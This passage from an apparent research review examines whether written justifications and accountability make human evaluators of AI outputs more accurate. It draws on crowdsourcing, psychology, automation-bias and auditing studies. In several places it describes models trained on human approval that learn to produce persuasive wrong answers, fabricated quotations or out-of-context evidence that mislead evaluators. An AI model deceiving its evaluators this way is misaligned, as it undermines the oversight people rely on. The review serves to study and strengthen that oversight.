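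Kutlu and colleagues report that the first workers misjudged 22% of pages and that review corrected 82% of these errors without introducing new ones, bringing accuracy to 96%. They give the same accuracy for one worker and four reviewers combined, so the 82% probably describes all four reviewers together. With a single reviewer, accuracy was 85%, only five points higher than for one worker with an excerpt and no review. Five separate workers with excerpts, who made as many judgments as one worker and four reviewers, reached 92%, so review added about four points.

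This kind of checking works best when the rating and the reason don't match. If a passage has misled the first worker, they will match, and the reviewer will start from that same passage.

### A randomised trial in which explanations did not help

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran a better-controlled experiment on a different task, writing multiple-choice reading questions. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of four writing procedures. The baseline group read a passage and wrote two questions about it, each with four answer options. The justification group did the same and also wrote one to three sentences per question explaining what reasoning it required and what made it hard. Each group produced around 1,500 questions.

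Good questions for this purpose are ones that people can answer and language models can't, so the researchers compared human and model accuracy. On questions where all the human checkers agreed, the gap for RoBERTa, a language model of the time, was 7.0 points in the baseline group and 5.5 in the justification group. For a second model, UnifiedQA, it was 2.9 points in both. A third group, whose members received expert feedback and had to requalify after each round, produced much larger gaps of 13.9 points for RoBERTa and 6.7 for UnifiedQA.

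Requiring justifications brought no improvement on the main measure, but two other results suggest it had some effect. RoBERTa was slightly less accurate on the full set of questions from the justification group than on the baseline group's (86.5% against 88.8%). When the researchers trained it on the passage and the answer options without the question, it scored 57.9% on the justification group's data and 69.9% on the baseline's, so the justification group's correct answers may have been harder to guess.

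One possible reason is that many of the explanations had little content. In a random sample of 100, about 48% were duplicates or near-duplicates (95% confidence interval 38 to 58%), and nearly all of these were trivial. One read "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question", which would fit almost any question. The rest were generally much better, with specific reasoning about the passage and the wrong options. Nangia and colleagues caution that explanations might work if the people running the task paid for good ones or screened out workers who wrote empty ones.

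In the trial, workers wrote questions rather than judging answers, so it doesn't contradict the web-page result. A person can write an easy question and explain it honestly, whereas a person who has to support a rating may discover that the rating is wrong. Nangia and colleagues also started with workers who had at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate, so there were fewer careless people to drive away. But the duplicates undermine the argument that faking a reason takes as much effort as doing the work, because someone who can reuse a sentence only has to write it once. Excerpts are harder to reuse because each has to come from the page in question.

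Other trials of free-text reasons were also less encouraging than the excerpt study. Kutlu and colleagues describe an image-labelling experiment by Chang and colleagues (2017) in which asking for justifications alone did not improve accuracy. They also mention MicroTalk, a 2016 system that had workers justify and then reconsider their answers. This raised accuracy, but by less than spending the same money on extra labels.

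### Reasons in preference annotation

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned some annotators to give reasons when comparing AI responses and others not to. Most projects ask either all annotators for reasons or none. Bansal and colleagues collected explanations from separate annotators for 50 instructions. This could have supported a small comparison, but they used the explanations only to understand why people's ratings and rankings conflicted.

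Requiring written reasons has not been enough to make annotators agree. In their 2024 dataset, Wang and colleagues required a justification with every preference, yet agreement was only 0.489 on a kappa scale that weights large disagreements more heavily. It rose to 0.878 after they kept the three most similar judgments per task and removed tasks where annotators still disagreed or had no overall preference. After similar filtering, agreement in the 2025 dataset was 0.890. Because there was no comparison group that gave no reasons, the 0.489 figure cannot show whether requiring them improved agreement.

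How annotators read the responses may matter more than the reason they give for their choice. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), researchers recorded how people read two responses before choosing between them. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other (p = 0.001), while going back and forth between the responses at least twice was more common among those who disagreed (p = 0.002). Annotators also picked a reason from a short list, such as "more accurate" or "more concise", and this choice was only weakly related to agreement (p = 0.055). However, annotators can agree without being accurate, for example because the same polished answer impressed them all.

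Fact-checking research gives a more direct hint that the source of a reason matters. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports experiments where crowd workers judged how true public statements were, cited a web page and wrote a justification. Workers whose justification included text copied from the cited page tended to make slightly smaller errors. The paper suggests that better workers are more likely to read the page, so copying may be a sign of care rather than the reason for the smaller errors. These workers were also copying from outside evidence, whereas an evaluator who copies from an AI's answer shows only that they read the answer.

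More work per verdict doesn't guarantee better verdicts. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators either scored outputs against a detailed list of criteria or chose the better of two. Scoring took a median of 4.73 minutes, about two and a half times as long as choosing (1.92 minutes), yet annotators who chose did better at identifying the outputs that the researchers had designed to be of higher quality. A list of criteria differs from a written justification, but both are appealing because they force people to consider specifics.

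### When a chatbot writes the reason

The effort argument assumes that workers must write the reason themselves. That assumption was reasonable when McDonnell and colleagues made the argument in 2016, but a worker can now paste the task into a chatbot and get a fluent, specific justification for either verdict in seconds.

Many crowd workers use language models to write their answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) that 30 to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. Rates can differ greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms, and their detection rules flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical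 Turk. The samples are small and detection rules make mistakes, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The problem extends to people who train commercial models. Cox (2026) reported in September that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work of training models (*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*).

Requiring text might even make matters worse. Annotators have much more reason to open a chatbot when they have to write 50 words than when they only have to click, and they may then copy its verdict as well as its wording. The rating would have the chatbot's weaknesses but look like a considered human judgment. I know of no study that has measured how often this happens, but comparing chatbot use with and without the text box would be an easy test.

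*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) disabled right-clicking and the copy shortcut on Mechanical Turk to make copying harder. Workers gave a label, a confidence rating and a short explanation, and the researchers reviewed every submission by hand. They still rejected 49.2% of submissions, mainly because the explanation was meaningless or obviously pasted. Submissions took 2 minutes 20 seconds on average and approved ones took 3 minutes, which implies about 1 minute 40 seconds for rejected ones. Requiring explanations did not stop careless people from submitting, but it helped the researchers spot them. This only works if someone reads the explanations, and it will help less as chatbots make careless work harder to recognize.

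Disabling copying also rules out the excerpt format that worked best on web pages, unless the form lets workers highlight a passage instead. Highlighting is probably better now, because even if a chatbot suggests a passage, the worker still has to find it on the screen.

### Writing against the clock

Writing takes longer than pasting. At 40 words a minute, an ordinary typing speed, two 15-word sentences take 45 seconds. Wang and colleagues asked for 50 to 250 words to justify a helpfulness score, which would take between 75 seconds and more than six minutes, so typing alone could fill a three-minute limit.

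The cost of losing a quarter of a three-minute check depends on how quickly evaluators find errors. Suppose they search at a steady rate and find half of all errors in three minutes. The chance of finding an error within t seconds is then

1 − 2^(−t/180)

If writing a reason does nothing to improve the search, it has these effects:

| Time limit | Time spent on the reason | Errors found without a reason | Errors found with a reason | Faster search needed to break even |
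|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 10 seconds (pasting an excerpt) | 50% | 48% | 6% |
| 3 minutes | 45 seconds (two sentences) | 50% | 41% | 33% |
| 10 minutes | 45 seconds (two sentences) | 90% | 88% | 8% |

Evaluators who write two sentences have to search a third faster to do as well as those who write nothing if the limit is three minutes, and 8% faster if it is ten. The last column compares only the time available for checking, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that evaluators find half of all errors in three minutes.

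The calculation treats all writing time as lost to checking, which is too pessimistic for some evaluators. Someone who starts to write "the article gives this figure", then stops and goes back to look for it, is still checking. But 45 seconds spent improving the wording of a reason is lost, and evaluators have a motive to spend time that way when they know someone will grade the text.

Cost matters even without a time limit, because a buyer can spend the same money on more verdicts. In the web-page study, the combined ratings of three workers with excerpts were right almost 90% of the time, while those of five workers without excerpts were right 84 to 86% of the time, depending on how the researchers combined them. At equal pay per rating, the ratings with excerpts were clearly the better purchase. If excerpts had doubled the time each rating took, as they did for Zaidan and colleagues, and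 workers had been paid twice as much, three ratings with excerpts would have cost as much as six without, and the advantage would have been much less certain.

### Material that nobody had optimised to deceive

The irrelevant web pages were often easy to recognise. One offered a download of Adobe Flash Player to someone looking for a radio programme, another showed a programming error, and a third was filled with mock Latin placeholder text. A worker would have recognised any of these as irrelevant within a few seconds. Some of the other pages may have been written to attract search traffic, but nobody had trained a system on these workers' verdicts until it produced pages they would wrongly accept.

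A search for supporting text can succeed even when the answer is wrong. Kutlu and colleagues expected workers to settle on one of the first plausible passages they found. On an ordinary web page, a passage that seems relevant usually is, but in an answer from a model trained on human approval, it may be a fabricated quotation or a real one taken out of context. Finding it would give the evaluator more reason to approve the answer.

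A single passage can show that a web page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant, and some workers who rejected pages entered "N/A" as their excerpt. With AI outputs, by contrast, a single passage can show that an answer is wrong but not that all of it is right. Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for excerpts only when workers called a page relevant, but decided against it because workers might then choose "not relevant" to save effort. For the same reason, a form that asked AI evaluators for evidence only when they found a fault would push them towards approval.

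Requiring written justifications could also have added little effort among Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who were already working hard when the trained model misled them. To help people like these, the requirement would have to change where they look, for instance by making them quote a passage from the source document instead of from the model's answer.

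## Having to answer to someone: what accountability experiments found

Writing a justification can take effort and send an evaluator back to the source even if nobody reads it. Evaluators who expect a reader also want that person to find their judgment sound, or at least acceptable. Psychologists usually test this motive by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgments in an interview and promising the rest anonymity. The participants have judged defendants, students, advertisements and flight instruments, so the results apply to AI outputs only by inference.

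### When an expected audience helps

In their 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability prompts self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reach a judgment than in what they conclude, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

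People who know the audience's view can simply adopt it. Those who cannot guess it prepare best by thinking of objections and checking whether their judgment holds up against them. People who have already taken a position mostly look for ways to defend it.

Tetlock (1983) tested whether it matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case, with the incriminating and exonerating parts in different orders, and judged whether the defendant was guilty. People often give too much weight to what they read first (a primacy effect). Participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict did not show this effect. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reports that they also remembered the evidence better. Participants who learned only after reading were still swayed by their first impressions, so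 the warning seems to have worked by changing how people read. Resistance to first impressions would be useful to an evaluator, since AI answers often open with a confident conclusion.

Tetlock and Kim (1987) asked participants to predict how other people had responded to a personality test, a task with right answers. Accountable participants made more accurate predictions and were less overconfident. Making the task seem more important increased overconfidence, so higher stakes alone don't explain the effect of accountability.

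### Readers whose views are known, and verdicts already given

Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. One group expected complete anonymity. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant. The researchers described this participant as liberal or conservative, or gave no description. Half of each group spent five minutes writing down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and half wrote them down afterwards.

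Coders scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means the writer saw only one side of the issue, and 3 means the writer clearly recognised at least two. The opinion scale also runs from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal views.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinion given first | Opinion, thoughts written first | Opinion, opinion given first |
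|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, those who didn't know their audience's views had the most complex thoughts, while those who knew them moved their opinions towards them. People who gave their opinions first didn't move them towards the audience's views, and their thoughts were simpler and more one-sided if they expected any audience.

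Tetlock and colleagues found that people adopted their audience's view only when they wrote down their thoughts first, apparently because they used the time to work out how the audience saw the issue. The researchers had expected people to adopt it almost automatically, whether or not they had time to think. So asking evaluators to write before deciding is not a safeguard on its own, because if they know what the reader wants, the extra thought may help them arrive at it.

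The order of writing and deciding made little difference to people who expected no audience (1.56 against 1.64). People gave more one-sided reasons only when they had already taken a position and expected to defend it. These people knew about the audience before giving their opinions, so an early warning did not keep their reasons balanced.

The experiment measured complexity and conformity, not accuracy, because questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty have no agreed correct answer. The highest average complexity score, 2.05, is well below the score for clearly recognising two sides. Answering to an unknown audience made people somewhat less one-sided, but most were still far from weighing the case for and against.

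Experienced professionals also adapt to their audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had account management, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies judge 12 advertisements in a simulated meeting. These departments tend to value different kinds of evidence. Accountability could make staff favour information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. In *The social context of accountability*, a study of 191 people rating job performance, accountable raters gave lower ratings after learning that a supervisor had a negative view. An evaluator in that position could approve fewer wrong outputs just by becoming stricter.

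How much the reader knows may also matter. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish justifying a view to someone who may know as much as you do from communicating it to someone who knows nothing about the subject. People often take an essay written to order as a sign of what its writer really believes. Those who expected to justify their judgments were less prone to this error, while those who expected only to pass on information were more prone to it. An annotator writing for a reviewer who will never open the source document is arguably closer to passing on information.

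### Answering for the process or for the result

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they reach a judgment (process accountability) or for whether the judgment is right (outcome accountability). Grading evaluators' written reasons is process accountability, while scoring their verdicts against gold labels is outcome accountability. Wen and colleagues did the latter, paying evaluators more for correct verdicts.

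Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared process and outcome accountability in experiments where people estimated the probability that others held particular attitudes. Process accountability improved calibration in one experiment, meaning that stated probabilities more closely matched how often the predictions came true, and improved discrimination in another. It did not improve overall accuracy in either, and participants made more use of irrelevant information. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, quote Siegel-Jacobs and Yates comparing outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, since it gives people a reason to succeed without telling them how.

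Most laboratory research favours process accountability. In their review, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list studies in which it led people to search more thoroughly, pay closer attention and become less attached to failing projects. They also give two reasons to doubt that these benefits carry over to ordinary workplaces:

- Laboratory participants usually don't know what their assessors consider a good procedure, so they look for one that almost anyone would accept. Employees usually do know, and can follow the approved procedure even if it is a poor one.
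- Researchers typically tell process-accountable participants that someone will interview them about how they made their decisions, which may make them feel that their views matter. People accountable for outcomes have often received only a score or a bonus. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may come from respectful treatment.

Many of the studies also compared process accountability with outcome accountability but had no group that was accountable for neither. If the process group did better, it could be just because outcome accountability made the other group do worse.

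Researchers in Berlin and Basel included the missing group in two experiments and found no benefit from justification. Participants used four visible features, such as leg length, to estimate how poisonous invented bugs were, and learned the right answer after each of 250 practice trials. In 20 of these trials, chosen at random, one group also had to explain their estimate in writing. Another person would later try to reproduce the estimate from the explanation, and the closer that person came, the better the writer's chance of winning a €50 voucher.

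In one experiment, with 144 participants and a rule that multiplied the features, people who justified their estimates did as well as those who did not, both in training and on new bugs. The test data were about five times as likely if justification made no difference as if it made one. In another, with 110 participants and a simpler rule that added the features, the test data were about eleven times as likely if justification had no effect as if it helped. Writing a reason left people slightly less confident in that estimate. The quality of people's reasons had little to do with their accuracy.

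These null results apply most directly to people who already have a motive to be accurate. Everyone in the two experiments earned money for good estimates and got immediate feedback, which may have left little room for justification to improve accuracy. Participants also wrote justifications only after giving an estimate, and on fewer than one trial in ten. Having to explain every verdict might change an evaluator's habits more. Still, the experiments tested process accountability in roughly the form an annotation project would use, and it did not make judgments better or worse.

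Chang and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion in a much larger experiment. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability, a mixture of the two, or no accountability. Over ten months, participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date, and write justifications. The researchers judged process-accountable forecasters on how well they followed guidelines for good forecasting, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. They gave outcome-accountable forecasters the same guidelines but judged them only on accuracy.

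Taken together, the accountable groups did better than the group without accountability. Forecasters accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and their lead grew over time. Forecasters accountable for both were also more accurate than those accountable for process alone. But the comments of process-accountable forecasters helped readers improve more, perhaps because those forecasters had to make their thinking clear to someone else. Written reasons may therefore help a second evaluator more than they help the writer.

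The experiment is evidence against the idea that accountability helps only when people know nothing about their audience's views. The forecasters knew the guidelines, which contained useful advice. They also learned who had been right as events unfolded, which evaluators of AI outputs usually don't. Chang and colleagues caution that the ranking of process and outcome accountability could depend on the versions they used, since vague or unsuitable guidelines would have put process accountability at a disadvantage.

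In a laboratory task where people learned to predict outcomes from several cues, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, found that process accountability made people stick too closely to the rules, while outcome accountability made them stray too far. Sticking too closely to the rules is a particular risk when a model learns from evaluators' verdicts, because the model can learn to produce whatever scores well under those rules.

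### Following a machine's advice

Research on automation is closer to the task of rating AI outputs. People who rely on an automated aid can overlook a problem because the aid did not detect it (an omission error), or follow a wrong instruction from the aid despite better evidence against it (a commission error). A commission error is similar to approving a wrong answer when the source that refutes it is on the same screen.

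Such errors are common when nobody has made people feel accountable. In *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges never were. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Only one student never followed it, and 23% followed it all six times. On average, they guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when 94% were, so they didn't simply think it was infallible.

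Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that, in a task of this kind, students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, lists an experiment by Shah and Bliss (2017) as finding similar benefits. This is some of the best evidence that expecting to answer to someone can make people less willing to accept a machine's mistakes.

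The results for professional pilots were weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that airline-style accountability demands did not significantly change pilots' performance in a flight simulator. Pilots already answer for their decisions every working day, so the prospect of one more conversation may have added little. The researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that pilots and students who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers had not assigned people to feel accountable. Careful people may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case a new requirement would not make careless people behave like them.

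Wilkins tested accountability without an authority figure in the room, which is how most online annotators work. Forty people played a computer game that involved sharing resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The resulting journal article, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), reports that the accountable players shared more. The two groups did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions or in how demanding they found the game. The result suggests that a remote audience can change behaviour, but it doesn't show that accountable people catch more of a machine's errors. The other players may also have made less effort because they thought nobody was recording their results.

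Sharing the job of checking can weaken accountability. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people monitored an automated system alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's performance to count cross-checked less, and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone. Annotation projects often collect several verdicts on each output and use the majority or the average, so an evaluator may reasonably think somebody else will catch a mistake.

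A faulty flight aid is easier to check than a persuasive AI answer. The aid gave a bare instruction, and a glance at the gauges would have exposed the mistake, so accountability could help by getting people to look. Checking a long argument takes much more work, and the evidence may seem to support it, as when an answer quotes a real passage out of context. Evaluators who are already working hard, as Wen and colleagues' were, may gain little from a stronger motive to check.

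### Irrelevant details and choices that are easy to defend

Thinking harder about everything can also make judgments worse. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grades and to judge how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. Some received only relevant facts, such as that the student, Robert, studied 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned that Robert played tennis a few times a month, or had never dated anyone for more than two months. At least 80% of people in a preliminary survey had judged each extra fact useless for the prediction. Half the undergraduates expected a taped interview about the information they had used, and the other half expected to stay anonymous.

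Irrelevant facts made everyone's predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The figures below show how far the average prediction was from the midpoint of the scale, the answer participants were to give if they had no useful information.

| Task and group | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, not accountable | 0.575 | 0.315 | 45% |
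| Grades, accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 | 82% |
| Child abuse, not accountable | 2.35 | 1.45 | 38% |
| Child abuse, accountable | 2.55 | 0.45 | 82% |

Each average comes from only 20 people, and the difference between accountable and anonymous participants was statistically significant by a modest margin in both tasks. The same people did both tasks, so the second result is not an independent replication.

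Accountability made people respond more strongly to whatever they had read, without making them better at telling what mattered. When they had only relevant facts, accountable people made predictions no more moderate than other people's. When they received extra facts that supported an extreme prediction, their predictions became more extreme than those of the anonymous group. These results count against the obvious explanation that accountable people play safe by staying near the middle.

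The thoughts they wrote down show how this happened. One accountable participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability and therefore of poor grades. Another decided that a cheerful student was probably superficial. A third thought that occasional tennis showed high energy, which would help with studying. Tetlock and Boettger had told everyone that the information might not be useful, so participants could have ignored it. The accountable participants seem to have treated each fact as something an interviewer might ask about.

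A persuasive wrong answer contains a lot of material of this kind, which may include an orderly structure, exact figures, technical terms and a quotation that is real but beside the point. These look like things a careful judge should consider, and an evaluator can easily mention them in a written reason, but they don't make up for a mistake in the one step the answer depends on.

Suppose an evaluator scores each feature of an answer from −10 (strong evidence that it is wrong) to +10 (strong evidence that it is right) and averages the scores. The evaluator spots a serious flaw and gives it −8. Four irrelevant details scored at 0 would bring the average up to −1.6, so the evaluator would still reject the answer, but with little conviction. If the details are impressive enough to earn +3 each, the average becomes +0.8 and the evaluator approves. These numbers are invented, and people do not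 literally average scores, but the example shows why irrelevant details chosen to please, which can reverse a judgment, are more dangerous than the neutral ones about Robert, which only weaken it.

Accountability may not always make dilution worse. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) notes that earlier studies of auditors had found that accountability did not affect the size of the dilution effect. An evaluator who has not yet noticed the flaw may also benefit from considering more of the answer. The harm arises when an evaluator has already seen the decisive evidence and gives too much weight to everything else.

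People who expect to justify a choice may also pick the option that is easiest to justify. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Simonson studied the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a cheap camera and a good one. Adding a third camera that costs as much as the good one but takes worse pictures should not affect the choice, but it gives the shopper a reason to pick the good camera, which is clearly better than the third. Simonson found that the effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others. Patil and colleagues mention a later study by Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) in which pressure to justify procedures also made people susceptible to the effect.

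The same thing could happen to an evaluator choosing among a short correct answer, a polished wrong one and a sloppier version of the wrong one. The evaluator could justify picking the polished answer as "clearer and better supported than the other long answer," which would be true and easy to write but irrelevant to which answer is correct. Forms that show only two responses avoid this problem, but evaluators can still choose whichever response is easier to praise.

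A chapter published by the National Academies lists greater susceptibility to "superficially plausible but specious reasoning" among the harmful effects of accountability. It cites Barber and colleagues (2003), who found that investment clubs, whose members have to convince one another, were more likely than individual investors to favour shares that came with good reasons to buy them, even though those reasons did not lead to better returns. Clubs differ from individuals in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of accountability. It resembles the problem of a persuasive AI answer more closely than most of the laboratory evidence does, because the arguments were persuasive but did not lead to better decisions.

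More recent work has not settled whether accountability does more good than harm. Hall (2015) also concludes that it can either reduce or amplify biases, and lists flawed performance evaluations among its harms. Differences in design can partly explain why later studies disagree. Chang and colleagues found a benefit when people had useful guidelines and months of feedback, while accountability did not improve estimates of poisonous bugs when people were already earning money for accuracy. None of these studies involved material that someone had optimised to win approval.

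### A typical rating job

Annotators on commercial projects usually know from the start that they must give a written reason for every verdict. This meets the condition that people expect to be accountable before they see the evidence, and may encourage more careful reading. But they often give the verdict before writing the reason, as with the ranking explanations that Wang and colleagues required in 2025. The opinion experiment suggests that reasons written in this order will be one-sided, so a reviewer who relies on them may not learn about doubts the annotator had before deciding.

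It is less clear whether annotators know their reader's views. The employer publishes its criteria but does not normally reveal which of two responses it prefers. Annotators therefore have less to go on than participants in the opinion experiment, who knew exactly where their audience stood on each issue and so had a specific position to adopt. Annotators may still guess the employer's preference, for instance if one response looks like the work of its newest model or if earlier feedback has rewarded long answers. They also know the published criteria, which a polished wrong answer may appear to meet.

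The reader may not be well informed either. A reviewer who has two minutes for each annotation and does not open the source can judge whether a reason is specific and grammatical, but not whether it is true. Annotators who realise this have little incentive to look up a quotation. They have more incentive if they know that reviewers check a random sample of the claims in their reasons against the source.

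An employer could also hold annotators accountable for accuracy by mixing in outputs it already knows to be right or wrong. The forecasting tournament suggests that this could work better than grading the reasons, particularly if each annotator gets individual feedback. If the test items contained only obvious mistakes, annotators would learn to catch only those, so the wrong outputs should include some that previous annotators approved, and the feedback should explain what they missed. Employers would need experts to find and check such outputs, and would have to keep replacing them as the model learned new ways to persuade.

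## Auditors, judges and appraisers who must write down their reasons

Some professionals routinely give written reasons for their verdicts, and the people they judge often want a favourable verdict. Of these, auditors are the most similar to evaluators of AI outputs, because a company under audit usually has an explanation for anything odd in its accounts and the auditor has to decide whether to believe it.

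### Accepting a client's explanation

Auditors compare a company's figures with what they expect. If the profit margin has jumped, they ask the managers why. The answer may be true, mistaken or a cover for fraud. An auditor who accepts an innocent explanation when the accounts are materially wrong has made the equivalent of a false positive.

Auditors record their evidence and conclusions in working papers, which a more senior auditor reviews. A justification memo in these papers sets out the reasons for a conclusion. It can become evidence if someone sues the audit firm.

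What auditors write can change what they believe. Koonce tested this in *Belief perseverance in audit analytical review* (1990), using an unusual change in a client's gross margin. Auditors who explained in writing how an innocent cause could account for the change came to believe in that cause more, while those who wrote an argument against it believed in it less. Evaluators who fill in a form justifying an approval are doing the first kind of writing.

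Some auditors wrote arguments both for and against the innocent explanation. Those who wrote the argument for it last seemed more likely to accept it than those who wrote the argument against it last. The result was only suggestive, but a form that asks for both sides should probably put the case against approval last.

In a thesis on audit judgment, Chung (1997) found that arguing against a conclusion made inaccurate judgments more accurate and accurate judgments less accurate. If it reversed a fifth of all verdicts, right and wrong alike, evaluators who had been right 70% of the time would fall to 62%. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' task-specific run, who were right only 41.5% of the time after the model's training, would improve to about 45%.

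Listing faults can also make reviewers easier to mislead. In *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk* (1996), Ballou had experienced auditors review a colleague's working paper. Telling them to write the usual review notes, on the paper's deficiencies and what the colleague should do next, made them more likely to accept a wrong explanation from the client. An aid that helped them recall relevant knowledge made them less likely to accept it, and the two effects cancelled out when reviewers had both the instruction and the aid.

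Ballou suggests that writing notes used up attention that reviewers needed for thinking of other explanations, since they also had to consider whether the papers were legible, consistent and arithmetically correct. The effects were stronger among reviewers who were already more likely to accept a wrong explanation. This is one of the few direct comparisons between writing and not writing, and its results favored not writing. However, the reviewers were writing instructions for a colleague, not reasons for their own verdicts.

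### A manager who trusts the client

An auditor often knows what the reviewing manager thinks of the client. In *The influence of auditors' justification processes on their decisions* (1996), Peecher gave some auditors a reviewer who wanted them to use the client's insights and others a reviewer who stressed objectivity or scepticism. According to Duh, Chang and Chen's *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments* (2007), auditors with the trusting reviewer found the client's explanation more plausible, but only when the client had a record of integrity. When the client's integrity was low, a sceptical reviewer did not make auditors more doubtful than the other reviewers did.

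Duh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Turner (2001) on how auditors search for evidence. Auditors with a trusting reviewer examined fewer pieces of evidence and mostly followed leads from the client's explanation. Auditors who did not know the reviewer's view generally behaved as if the reviewer were sceptical, which fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability. An evaluator who checks only the passages that an AI answer quotes searches like the auditors who followed the client's leads.

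Duh and colleagues ran their own experiment with 136 auditors at a large firm in Taiwan, 82 of whom learned their manager's attitude. The auditors rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the client's explanation accounted for an anomaly, and rated it again after learning the attitude. They expected to explain their judgments at a meeting but did not write reasons. One task concerned a rise in profit margins, which has no standard method of assessment, and the other concerned price discrepancies in purchase orders, for which auditors have clearer rules.

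| Manager's attitude | Profit margins, before → after | Purchase orders, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the client | 62.5 → 70.0 | 72.0 → 65.3 |
| Objective | 67.3 → 64.6 | 70.6 → 62.5 |
| Sceptical | 73.1 → 64.6 | 68.0 → 59.3 |

The researchers conclude that the manager's attitude swayed auditors in the profit-margin task but not in the purchase-order task. The evidence is weaker than it looks. In the profit-margin task, the change in ratings differed by 16 points between the trusting manager's group and the sceptical manager's group, but 10.6 of those points came from a difference in initial ratings, made before anyone knew the manager's attitude. The final ratings were only 5.4 points apart, which was not statistically significant, although an analysis that adjusted for the initial ratings did find a significant difference. The groups had only 11 to 16 people each. The experiment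 also set no correct answer, so it cannot show whether the client's explanation misled anyone.

If the pattern is real, clear rules protect auditors from a reviewer's preferences. Evaluators who test a program against a fixed specification would then be better protected than those who decide which of two essays is more helpful.

### Three kinds of justification memo

The format of a memo also matters. In *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees* (2003), Agoglia, Kida and Hanno gave auditors a case based on a company that had suffered a fraud. The auditors assessed its control environment, meaning the management attitudes and arrangements that should prevent fraud, and wrote one of three memos:

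- A supporting memo gave evidence for the auditor's conclusion.
- A balanced memo gave the important positive and negative evidence.
- A component memo gave positive and negative evidence for each part of the control environment separately.

Auditors who wrote component memos had the most favourable view of the company's defences against fraud.

A follow-up by Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis, *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors’ Ability to Identify*, allows a better check on accuracy. In a similar case with 126 pieces of evidence, 54 auditors wrote memos and then rated ten risk factors from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely). People who had worked on the real audit had classified four of the factors as serious weaknesses and six as strengths, and three audit partners confirmed these classifications.

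| | Supporting memo | Balanced memo | Component memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the four weaknesses | 3.89 | 3.94 | 5.61 |
| Average rating of the six strengths | 6.89 | 7.43 | 7.28 |
| Gap between strengths and weaknesses | 3.00 | 3.49 | 1.67 |
| Positive points in the memo | 7.9 | 14.6 | 33.4 |
| Negative points in the memo | 13.1 | 13.3 | 18.5 |

Auditors who wrote component memos were more lenient and also worse at telling weaknesses from strengths. They wrote down more negative points than anyone else, but also far more positive ones. Agoglia and colleagues argue that each piece of evidence counts for less as the total grows, so a long list of minor strengths can hide a few serious weaknesses. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students similarly gave too much weight to irrelevant facts.

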